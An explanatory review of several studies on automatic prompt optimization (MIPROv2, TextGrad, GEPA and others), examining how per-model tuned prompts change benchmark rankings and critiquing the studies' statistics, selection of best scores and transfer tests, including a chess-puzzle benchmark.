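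Tuning can also be unfair. It gives every model the same search effort instead of the same wording, but a particular search can suit some models better than others. The search may also miss the best prompt or return one that is worse than the original.

According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

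### How MIPROv2 and TextGrad work

Both studies use optimizers that do more than Automatic Prompt Engineer, which picks one instruction from a list. MIPROv2 chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations together. It is part of DSPy, a software library that treats a prompt as a program with adjustable parts.

1. Run the target model on training questions and keep the cases in which its answer scores well. The question and the model's own output, including any reasoning, become a possible demonstration. This is called *bootstrapping*.
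2. Give the proposer a summary of the data set, a description of the program, some of the demonstrations and the results of earlier attempts, and have it write several instructions.
3. Combine one of the instructions with one set of demonstrations and score the combination on the selection set.
4. Update a statistical estimate of which instructions and demonstrations go with high scores, and use it to pick the next combination.
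5. After a fixed number of trials, return the combination with the best score.

Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations make 100 combinations. The estimate in step 4 lets the search try only a fraction of them, mostly ones whose parts have already done well. This kind of search is called Bayesian optimization.

TextGrad instead revises a single instruction repeatedly, using written criticism to guide each change. It is named after the gradients used to train neural networks, which are numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the error.

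1. The target model answers a small batch of training questions with the current instruction.
2. A second model, called the critic, reads the answers and how they scored, and describes what went wrong and how a different instruction might help.
3. The optimizer rewrites the instruction to follow this advice.
4. The target model tries the new instruction on the selection set, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher.
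5. The process repeats with another batch.

Like the proposer in Hu and Tang's experiments, TextGrad's critic works from the target model's mistakes, not just from correct input–output pairs.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

Aali and colleagues, also at Stanford, first released their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. One of its contributors, Yifan Mai, also worked on the SAP study. They tested six models on three general benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four medical ones (MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets), with between 308 and 1,000 test questions each. Every model took every benchmark with five kinds of prompt:

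- HELM's usual prompt, with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning
- HELM's instruction in DSPy's format, which adds 138 tokens
- the same again with a request to reason step by step before answering, which adds 164 tokens in total
- Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search (BFRS), which bootstraps demonstrations as MIPROv2 does but tries random sets of them and doesn't look for new instructions
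- MIPROv2

BFRS ran 16 trials and MIPROv2 ran 13, with at most three demonstrations in each prompt. Both took demonstrations from a training set and scored the candidate prompts on a separate selection set. The selection sets had 100 questions for four of the benchmarks, 90 for GPQA, 62 for MedBullets and 35 for MMLU-Pro. HELM's software then scored all the final answers the same way.

The table shows percentage scores averaged over the seven benchmarks. The last column is the best score in each row minus the HELM score.

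| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy format | With reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Best gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
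| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 6.1 |

When each model gets its best prompt, the order of the models changes on five of the seven benchmarks. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtakes o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench. The average gap between them shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.4, though the gap on GPQA widens from 0.6 points to 4.3. Qwen3 4B comes last on all seven benchmarks with HELM's prompt but second on GSM8K with its best one.

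The paper doesn't say which model was the proposer for MIPROv2. In DSPy, the target model writes its own instructions unless the user names another model, so each of the six models may have written its own. The choice of proposer would matter for a claim about MIPROv2, because Qwen3 4B probably writes much weaker instructions than Claude. It matters little for the main results, because the prompt that only adds a request for reasoning needs no proposer and does equally well.

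### How much of the gain needed tuning

Asking the models to reason raises the average from 60.5 to 66.2, which is more than 90% of the total gain. Aali and colleagues report this and recommend the reasoning prompt because BFRS and MIPROv2 add more than 1,700 tokens to every question for about the same accuracy. The finding is credible, partly because one of the researchers, Christopher Potts, also helped create MIPROv2.

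It also changes what the study can say about static prompts. The reasoning prompt is itself static, because every model receives the same text for a given benchmark. The total gain from tuning can be split into two parts:

gain from tuning = gain from a better shared prompt + gain from fitting the prompt to the model

In this study, the first part averages 5.7 points and the second averages less than half a point. Only the second part is a reason to tune the instructions separately for each model.

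Most of the evidence that rankings depend on the prompt also comes from the choice between two static prompts: HELM's, which made most of the models answer without thinking first, and the reasoning prompt. Switching all six models from HELM's prompt to the reasoning prompt is enough to change their order on the same five benchmarks. Then switching each model to its best prompt reorders the models on three of the benchmarks and breaks a tie on a fourth. In every pair that swaps places at this second stage, the two models' final scores have overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

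A controlled comparison on MedCalc-Bench supports this. Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and demonstrations the same and removed only the reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B's average rose from 8.7% to 21.7%, and GPT-4o's rose from 19.9% to 26.8%.

Asking for reasoning did not help o3 Mini, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. Its best average came from HELM's instruction in DSPy's format. Models that reason by default have since become common, and o3 Mini's results are probably the best guide to how they would behave, although one model is limited evidence.

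The prompt format made a surprising difference on some benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% on GPQA with HELM's prompt and 55.8% with the same instruction in DSPy's format. Asking the model to reason didn't raise its score further. On GSM8K, DSPy's format lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 84.0% to 77.3%. Some of the HELM scores come from the public leaderboard rather than new runs, so software differences could explain a little of this. Llama's 15-point change more likely means that its replies didn't match the format the scorer required, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

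The SAP study, like this one, found that prompts can change a ranking, but tuning does seem to help beyond reasoning alone in one of Aali and colleagues' extra tests. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% in DSPy's format, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. The researchers note that this brings it close to GPT-4o, which scored 81.7% on HELM's leaderboard. But GPT-4o got that score with a static prompt, so the table compares a tuned small model with an untuned large one, a kind of comparison Perez and colleagues warned about in 2021.

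### The small model that passed a large one

With each model's best prompt, Qwen3 4B scores slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B on three of the seven benchmarks, despite having about one eighteenth as many parameters. It leads by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MedCalc-Bench. Each of these benchmarks has 1,000 questions, and the 95% intervals are about 2 to 3 points on either side of a score, so the two models are roughly level on these three. Llama averages 3.8 points higher across all seven.

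Even a rough tie is a big change from the result with HELM's prompt, where Llama leads by almost 20 points on MMLU-Pro. Aali and colleagues also ran GEPA on this benchmark, so each of the two models has six scores.

| Prompt for MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Llama's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM prompt | 64.7 | 44.9 | 19.8 |
| DSPy format | 62.7 | 41.7 | 21.0 |
| With reasoning | 68.5 | 66.2 | 2.3 |
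| BFRS | 68.5 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 56.5 | 68.6 | −12.1 |
| GEPA | 63.4 | 55.1 | 8.3 |

The last three rows all use prompts tuned for each model, yet the gap between the models ranges from 8 points in Llama's favour to 12 points in Qwen's. The choice of optimizer matters a great deal for these two models, although Aali and colleagues conclude from the GEPA run that it matters less than the fact that leaderboards can shift. Any of the three gaps could have appeared on a leaderboard described only as using "prompts tuned for each model".

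MIPROv2 left Llama 8.2 points below its score with HELM's untuned prompt. The paper gives no explanation, but the small selection set is an obvious possible cause. MMLU-Pro had only 35 questions for choosing among the candidates, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, and a poor candidate could easily have scored highest. DSPy recommends at least 200 examples for MIPROv2, and MMLU-Pro was the only benchmark with fewer. However, the other five models had the same 35 questions, and only o3 Mini also fell below its HELM score, by one point.

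### Picking the best prompt on the test scores

The "best gain" for each model appears to come from the highest of its five reported test scores. The paper doesn't describe using the selection set to choose between the five methods. This brings back selection inflation at the last stage, even though BFRS and MIPROv2 selected their candidates on separate questions.

Picking the highest of five noisy scores for each model can inflate the results. Using each model's best method instead of the reasoning prompt raises the average by less than half a point, so the average is inflated by no more than that. The inflation matters more when models are close. On MedCalc-Bench, Llama's best score is 22.5%, with the reasoning prompt, and Qwen's is 22.7%, with BFRS. That gap is two questions in a thousand, so picking the highest scores could easily decide which model ranks first.

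Taking the highest score also hides failures. Llama scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro with the prompt from MIPROv2, but the comparison uses its highest score, 68.5%. A company that had tuned Llama with MIPROv2, as the case for tuning assumes, would have ended up with the lower-scoring prompt. Choosing the method on the selection set and reporting whatever score followed would have shown the risk of tuning as well as the benefit.

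Some test questions may also have been used to tune the prompts. Aali and colleagues state that neither optimizer saw the test questions, but their published counts for two benchmarks are hard to reconcile with this. The training and selection sets for MedBullets have 246 and 62 questions, which add up to 308, the same as the number of test questions. For GPQA, 358 and 90 add up to 448, the size of the benchmark's main set, and the test uses 446 questions. If these are the same questions, BFRS and MIPROv2 had an unfair advantage on two of the seven benchmarks. The advantage can't have been large, because averaged over the six models, neither method beat the reasoning prompt by more than about 0.3 points on either benchmark.

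A standard test for paired answers confirmed that the reasoning prompt, BFRS and MIPROv2 each beat HELM's prompt when all models and benchmarks are pooled. It didn't test whether any change in the rankings was real. Aali and colleagues resampled the questions and found that the direction of the rank shifts stayed stable, but they ran each optimizer only once. Another run of MIPROv2 on Llama might have given 68% or 56%. The confidence intervals don't cover this variation between runs, which the researchers leave to future work. They also warn that developers could game leaderboards with tuned prompts unless they had to report how much searching they did.

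### Five unnamed models at SAP

In a study published in April 2026, Sadjoli and colleagues tuned prompts for five models from 2024, which they don't name for confidentiality reasons. Models A, B and C are closed and also accept images. Models D and E are open, with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters.

The tests used GSM8K, OpenbookQA's science questions, five subjects from MMLU and five private data sets from SAP. Two of the private sets contain questions users might ask a business chatbot, one about product documentation and the other about SAP's products. The other three involve sorting requests into three types, turning requests into structured database queries, and extracting fields from delivery notes.

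GPT-4o served as the critic for every model. The researchers used TextGrad to tune the instructions on all eight data sets, with batches of five training questions. They ran eight rounds of three rewrites, or 24 rewrites per model and data set, and checked each rewrite on up to 100 selection questions. On the three public data sets, they also ran a light version of MIPRO to tune instructions and demonstrations together.

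Tuning the instructions changed the rankings a lot. After TextGrad, the best model on GSM8K changed from Model B to the 8-billion-parameter Model D, which scored 93.0%, and the best model on MMLU changed from Model C to Model B. Kendall's tau between the original and tuned rankings averaged 0.23 over the eight data sets for TextGrad and 0.36 over the three public ones for MIPRO.

### What Kendall's tau means with five models

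Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. If C is the number of pairs that keep their order and D the number that swap, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Five models make ten pairs. On the product consultancy questions, the order went from C, A, D, E, B to E, A, B, D, C. Three pairs kept their order and seven swapped, so τ is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. A τ of 0.23 means that about six pairs in ten keep their order, and 0.36 means about seven.

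Five models form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes τ by 0.2. If the second ranking were a random shuffle, τ would still be 0.4 or higher 24% of the time. Averages over several data sets vary less. With random shuffles, the average of eight would fall within about 0.28 of zero in 95% of cases, and the average of three within about 0.46. The observed averages of 0.23 and 0.36 lie inside their respective ranges, so the results are compatible with tuned rankings that are unrelated to the untuned ones.

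Models with nearly equal scores would change order even without tuning. On GSM8K, the original scores ran from 80.7% to 85.0%, a difference of 13 answers out of 300. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a new set of 300 questions could easily have changed the order under the same prompt. On OpenbookQA, all five models finished within 2.4 points of each other after tuning. On sorting requests, where the models were further apart and tuning barely changed their scores, τ was 0.95. Isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing these τ values with the τ between two rankings that used the same static prompt on different questions, which the study doesn't report.

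Some changes were too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K, Model D started 2 points behind Model A and led by 11 points after tuning. Model A's score rose from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA, and Model B's rose from 24.6% to 73.1% on the delivery notes.

### Right answers in the wrong format

The paper's examples suggest that many of the large gains came from getting models to put the final answer where the scorer looks for it. In one GSM8K problem, Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but its last sentence gave that answer and then added that this was after 10 years. The scorer takes the last number in the reply, so it recorded 10 and marked the answer wrong. The original instruction only asked for a step-by-step solution. The tuned one also told the model to highlight the final answer at the end, and the reply then ended with 91.

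Similar faults appear elsewhere. Model E scored zero because it surrounded a database query with explanations, which caused an error in the scoring program. The tuned instruction included a direction to omit the explanations. Model B had returned empty values for the delivery notes. On OpenbookQA, Model A reached 97.4% with just a few random demonstrations added to the original prompt, so its earlier errors were evidently not due to a lack of science knowledge.

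Sadjoli and colleagues count these as improvements in following instructions, which is fair for a company whose software has to read the output. But in the GSM8K case, nobody had told the model that the last number in its response would be scored as its answer, so it makes little sense to call Model D worse at arithmetic before tuning or better at it afterwards. Stating the answer format in the shared prompt, or using a more careful scorer, might have removed much of the difference without any tuning.

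Tuning also created faults of this kind. The prompt that MIPRO produced for Model E on MMLU didn't make clear that the solved questions were only examples. Model E answered all of them before it reached the real question, and the scorer read the first answer it found. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o relied on an implicit cue that Model E missed, and they recommend checking that the critic and the target model are compatible before tuning. MIPRO also lowered Model C's score on GSM8K from 92.7% to 82.3%, and Model A's on OpenbookQA from 97.4% to 85.4%.

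### The small and the large open model

If small models depended more on wording than large ones, tuning should help Model D (8 billion parameters) more than Model E (123 billion). The table shows Model E's lead over Model D before and after TextGrad on six of the data sets. A negative number means Model D was ahead.

| Data set | Test questions | Kendall's τ | Lead before | Lead after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
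| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Sorting requests | 158 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Product documentation | 61 | 0.53 | −4.1 | −0.4 |
| Product consultancy | 74 | −0.40 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Database queries | 56 | 0.00 | −0.2 | 12.8 |

Tuning helped the larger model more on three of the six, and the smaller one clearly more on only one. In the Stanford results, by contrast, the smallest model gained most, but much of that gain came from reasoning, and SAP's original GSM8K instruction already asked for step-by-step work.

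The largest change, on the database queries, is also the least reliable, because SAP had only 56 examples and tested on all of them, including the 47 used for training and the 7 used for selection. The MMLU results are hard to check because three of the four columns of MMLU scores in the paper's appendix are identical to the GSM8K scores. This looks like a printing error, since the repeated scores would make Model D the best on MMLU and give a τ of 0.2, whereas in the text Model B is the best and τ is 0.4.

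### What one run and five hidden names leave open

Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each model once per data set and method. On the consultancy questions, Model C's score fell from 68.2% to 64.9%, which moved it from first place to last. Its original prompt may already have suited it, this particular tuning run may have gone badly, or the 74 test questions may be too few to tell. Repeating the tuning several times for each model would show how much its final score varies. A difference between two models means little if it is smaller than that variation.

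Because of the anonymity, other researchers can't rerun the tests, check which version of a model SAP used, or find out whether a model was trained on GSM8K. Five of the eight data sets are also private.

It also hides a possible conflict in the design. Model A accepts images, came out in 2024, and has a context length of 128,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, which fits both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o may therefore have written prompts for itself or a close relative. GPT-4o also judged the answers to both sets of chatbot questions, rating each from one to five against a reference answer. TextGrad could therefore have taught the models to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly but that aren't necessarily better. Model A doesn't seem to have benefited more than the others, since Models B and E gained more on both sets.

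The researchers never tested the prompt tuned for one model on the other four, which they list among their limitations. This simple experiment would have been the most useful addition to the study. If Model D's instruction for GSM8K had raised all five models to about 90%, a better shared prompt would have been enough. If it had helped only Model D, that would have been evidence that models need different instructions.

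## One strong model writing chess instructions for eight others

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran the transfer test missing from the SAP study. They used a strong model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to propose prompts tuned for each of eight other models, then tried each model's prompt on the rest. Gemini solves 55.4% of the test puzzles itself, while the eight target models start between 6% and 32%.

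### The puzzles

The 1,118 puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each starts from a position in which one side has a winning tactic, and the solution takes one to five moves. Lesort and colleagues at the research centre imec split the puzzles into training and test sets of 559 each, with nearly the same mix of solution lengths and difficulty ratings.

For every move, the model receives the position in a standard text notation, the side to move and the legal moves. It must reply with one move in JSON, and a reply that the scoring program can't read counts as wrong. The model gets credit for a puzzle only if all its moves match the published solution, which makes long puzzles very hard. A model that finds the right move 70% of the time would solve about 17% of the five-move puzzles (0.7⁵) if its errors were independent.

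The search began with the same short sentence for all eight models: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Fixed text around it described the inputs and the reply format. The researchers chose a plain starting point to see what each optimizer could add, so the study doesn't show whether optimizers beat prompts carefully handwritten for each model. They ran six optimizers three times on every model, except for one pairing of model and optimizer that was impossible, which left 141 runs. The whole study cost about $800.

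### Six optimizers, four with a proposer

| Optimizer | What it changes | Uses the proposer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BootstrapFewShot (BFS) | Demonstrations | No |
| BootstrapRandomSearch (BRS) | Demonstrations | No |
| COPRO | Instruction | Yes |
| GEPA | Instruction, which can include examples | Yes |
| MIPROv2 | Both | Yes |
| SIMBA | Both | Yes |

BFS adds some of the target model's own correct answers to the prompt. BRS, which Aali and colleagues called BFRS, tries several such sets and keeps the best. Neither method uses another model, so any gain from them is not due to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

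COPRO has the proposer write ten versions of the instruction, keeps the best and refines them over three rounds. MIPROv2 searches over instructions and demonstrations together. SIMBA runs the target model several times on the same puzzles and looks for puzzles where the model's answers vary. It then either adds a successful answer as a demonstration or has the proposer compare good and bad attempts and write a rule.

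Every optimizer used its recommended settings, so some made more model calls than others. The results show how well the optimizers work as supplied, not which has the best search strategy.

### How GEPA works

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a search method that keeps a pool of prompts and revises one at a time (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

1. Divide the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the starting prompt on every example in the selection set.
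2. Choose a prompt from the pool to revise, with a preference for prompts that do best on many individual examples.
3. Run the target model with this prompt on a few examples from the feedback set. The chess study used three at a time.
4. Show the proposer the prompt, the target model's replies, their scores and written feedback on each, and ask for a better instruction.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
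6. When the budget of model calls runs out, return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 2 is the "Pareto" part. Suppose prompt A solves puzzles 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only 1. GEPA drops C because A solves puzzle 1 and others too. It keeps B, despite its lower average score, because only B solves puzzle 4. A is among the best on three puzzles and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5.

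This keeps the search from only revising one prompt that did well early. When Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA always revise the prompt with the highest average score instead, its mean gain across four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

In the chess study, the feedback to the proposer in step 4 marks each reply as unreadable, illegal, or legal but wrong, and it can include the right move. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore doesn't have to solve a puzzle to write advice about it. For a legal but wrong move, the feedback includes a recommendation to recheck "forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies".

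### Four of the eight models improved

The table shows each model's accuracy with the starting instruction and the average change over three runs, in percentage points. Bold marks a gain that Lesort and colleagues found statistically significant, and a dash means the optimizer returned the starting prompt every time.

| Model | Start | BFS | BRS | COPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
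| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | +0.6 | **+1.5** | **+0.4** | **+2.0** | **+1.3** | not possible |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | **+1.0** | **+1.3** | **+0.7** | **+2.0** | −0.2 | **+0.9** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | – | +0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | **+1.8** | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | **+6.1** | **+6.9** | +2.8 | +0.7 | **+6.7** | **+7.6** |
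| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | −8.5 | – | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | −3.0 | −1.3 | – | +0.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, improving by 7.57 points with SIMBA, or about 42 more puzzles solved. It overtook GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, which had both started more than 5 points ahead. But Muse Spark reached 32.7% with its own best optimizer, about six puzzles behind Flash Lite's 33.9%, so a new set of puzzles could easily reverse their order.

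No optimizer improved Luna's average, and BFS lowered it by 8.5 points, a drop larger than any gain in the study. BFS adds demonstrations without checking that they help, while BRS checks them and in all three runs found nothing better than the starting prompt.

Luna's replies average about 1,500 tokens, most of them presumably reasoning. The demonstrations go straight from the position to the move, which may have discouraged Luna from reasoning. Muse Spark, which writes even longer replies, also lost points with BFS. The paper reports reply lengths only for the starting prompt, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

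The other three significant improvements are each about 2 points, or 10 to 11 puzzles. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. They made 43 comparisons, excluding the combinations in which the prompt never changed, so at the 5% level we would expect about two false positives if no optimizer had any effect. They found 14 significant gains, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

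The tests account for variation between runs on the same 559 puzzles, but not for the choice of puzzles. If DeepSeek's old and new prompts gave different results on 10% of puzzles, the standard error of its 1.8-point gain would be about 1.3 points (√(0.10/559)), so the gain might not appear on another set. Flash Lite's gain is much more likely to recur, because its standard error would be only 2.1 points even if its two prompts gave different results on a quarter of the puzzles.

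### What the prompts contained

Lesort and colleagues sorted the text of each model's best prompts into chess advice, formatting instructions, examples and *persona framing*, which gives the model a role to play. GEPA's winning prompts averaged between 2,100 and 3,600 characters and contained long chess advice, formatting instructions and a persona. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, with about 78% of the text being examples and the rest chess advice.

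The paper prints one of these SIMBA prompts in full. It consists of the starting instruction and three solved puzzles, with no new advice. The average of 22% chess advice implies that at least one of the other two runs added some, but the demonstrations seem to have produced most of the improvement. BFS and BRS gained 6 to 7 points on Flash Lite by adding demonstrations alone.

As in the SAP study, formatting instructions can raise a score without making the model better at the task, because a correct move in an unreadable reply counts as wrong. Lesort and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some of the illegal moves they recorded could be badly formatted replies. With the starting prompt, the illegal-move rate was 9.0% for Muse Spark, 4.9% for Flash Lite and at most 2.5% for the other six.

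Correcting these replies would probably explain only a small part of Flash Lite's 7.6-point gain. If they were spread evenly over easy and hard positions, correcting all of them would raise its accuracy by about 2 points. Jev 1.13 provides a cleaner check because it picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make a formatting error or an illegal move. Its 2-point gain with GEPA must come from choosing different moves.

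On other tasks, format matters more. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49% of the runs scored below the starting prompt. Only one task improved under all six optimizers. It required ratings in a structured JSON format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default. The largest gain on that task was 6.8 points, compared with 1.1 on any other task.

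An optimizer can also raise accuracy by breaking the required format. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt asked for only a JSON object, but the optimized prompts led Haiku to reason first. This raised its accuracy from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%, depending on the optimizer, even though 14–47% of replies hit the 200-token limit before reaching an answer. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, no replies were cut off, and MIPROv2 went from the worst of their three optimizers to the best.

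To avoid cutting replies off, the chess researchers set their own length limits after preliminary tests. Reporting reply lengths for the optimized prompts too would show whether any of the gains came from longer reasoning.

*LLM CHESS (2025)* describes one way to separate instruction-following from chess skill. Models first play an opponent that makes random legal moves, so most of the difficulty lies in following the test's rules. Those that do particularly well then play a chess engine.

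### Do proposers help their own family?

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which gained the most, is from the same family as the proposer, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The proposer may write instructions that suit Flash Lite, perhaps because the two models had similar training. Lesort and colleagues did not test this, and their results give little support for it. BRS, which uses no proposer, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.9 points, about as much as MIPROv2 (6.7) and SIMBA (7.6). GEPA, which relies heavily on the proposer's writing, raised it by only 0.7 points, less than it did for DeepSeek, Jev or Qwen.

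With only one proposer, a family effect can't be distinguished from a target model that responds well to any change in its prompt. A test needs at least one proposer and one target from each of two families, A and B, run in every combination. Here is an invented set of gains, in points.

| Proposer | Target from family A | Target from family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From family A | 8 | 3 |
| From family B | 6 | 1 |

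A researcher who had only the first row would see a gain of 8 points within the family and 3 outside it. The second row shows that A's target gains 5 points more than B's whichever model writes the prompt. Proposer A is also simply better, by 2 points on both targets. If G(p, t) is the gain when a proposer from family p writes for a target from family t, the family effect is

½ × [G(A, A) + G(B, B) − G(A, B) − G(B, A)]

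This is ½ × (8 + 1 − 3 − 6) = 0 in the example. The proposers' overall strength and the targets' overall responsiveness cancel out. For chess, the researchers would also need to use the same optimizer, training puzzles and number of calls for every combination of proposer and target, and repeat each combination several times. BRS would be a useful control, since it shows how much each target gains with no proposer.

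*Large Language Models as Optimizers (2023)* reports part of such a design for GSM8K. When the target was Google's PaLM 2-L, instructions from two versions of PaLM 2-L gave higher accuracy (80.2% and 79.9%) than those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (78.5%) and GPT-4 (74.5%). When the target was text-bison, another Google model, its own instruction was best (68.5%), but GPT-3.5's (66.5%) beat PaLM 2-L's (64.4%). No OpenAI model was tested as a target, so Google's models may have been better at writing instructions for this task in general. The paper also lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair, which makes small differences unreliable.

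Studies of questions written by models have the same problem. In *Beyond Reactivity (2025)*, GPT-5 scored 0.95 at retrieving the relevant information from test data written by GPT-5-mini, but 0.56 on data written by Claude Sonnet 4. The gap could be a large family effect, or Claude's data might be harder for every model. *DynamicMCPBench (2026)* compares many models on tasks from their own family and from others. Models averaged only 0.5 points better on their own family's tasks, but individual models ranged from 28 points better to 19 points worse. We can therefore infer little about families in general from one model's result, such as Flash Lite's.

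Some models do seem to favour their own family when they judge answers. *Play Favorites (2025)* uses a statistical model to estimate this bias, and finds it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. This evidence is about judging, so it doesn't show whether a model also favours its own family when it writes instructions.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback? (2026)* shows that a crossed design is feasible by testing each model both as a student that receives feedback and as a teacher that gives it. Results varied much more between students than between teachers. If prompt optimization works the same way, Flash Lite's large gain may depend more on Flash Lite than on the model that wrote its instructions.

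### Moving the prompts between models

To test whether the prompts contained general advice, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it to all the others. The eighth model, Luna, supplied none because its best prompt was the starting one, but it still received the other seven. Across the 49 pairs of source and target models, the new prompt raised the average score in 31, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two.

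The prompt from Flash Lite, which had helped its own model most, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. Jev's prompt raised all seven, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Excluding Jev's prompt leaves a much less favourable balance of 24 gains and 16 losses.

Jev's prompt may have worked for many models because it contained more advice about chess and less about format. When GEPA runs on Jev, every failure is a legal but wrong move, so the proposer never gets feedback about unreadable replies. This is a guess, and it assumes that the prompt came from GEPA, the best optimizer for Jev on average.

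The researchers chose the seven prompts by test score, taking each model's highest-scoring run across all the optimizers, and then measured transfer on the same 559 test puzzles. Choosing prompts this way most directly inflates the source models' own results, because each prompt scored highest partly through luck on those puzzles. It could also inflate the transfer results if a prompt's advice or examples happen to suit these particular puzzles.

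The largest transfer gain needs the same caution. Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged over three runs with GEPA, its own best optimizer. But the 17.6% comes from one prompt that the researchers picked for its high test score on Jev, while the 16.3% includes the weaker GEPA runs.

The researchers also didn't adjust the significance tests for transfer for multiple comparisons. There were 56 comparisons, including the source models' own results, so about three false positives would be expected if no prompt had any effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers every time it ran with the same prompt. This left no variation to test against, so the researchers marked any nonzero difference for Haiku as significant, and one extra solved puzzle would be enough.

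### From puzzles to play

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether models with better puzzle scores played better chess. Three of the four improved models played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from ten starting positions. They played each position three times with the starting prompt and three times with their best puzzle prompt. Each game lasted at most ten moves.

The researchers scored each legal move a model played by its *regret*, which is how much worse Stockfish rated it than the best available move. Regret is measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and lower is better.

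| Model | Mean regret before | After | Median before | After | Games lost by checkmate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 | 53 | 8 | 8 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 | 4,517 | 47 | 33 | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 | 7,030 | 71 | 48 | 14 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Mean regret fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the mean depends largely on a few very bad moves, because missing or allowing a checkmate can add thousands of centipawns to the regret for a single move. Their medians and checkmate losses fell more clearly, though the drop from 14 losses to 9 in 30 games could easily be luck.

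The test is too small to rule out a real improvement. For Flash Lite, the three repeats are consistent with anything from a drop in mean regret of about 14 centipawns to a rise of about 7. The regret scores also leave out illegal attempts, which ended the game. Flash Lite made 10 illegal attempts out of 267 with its optimized puzzle prompt, compared with 5 out of 278 before, so the prompt doesn't seem to have made it better at following the format.

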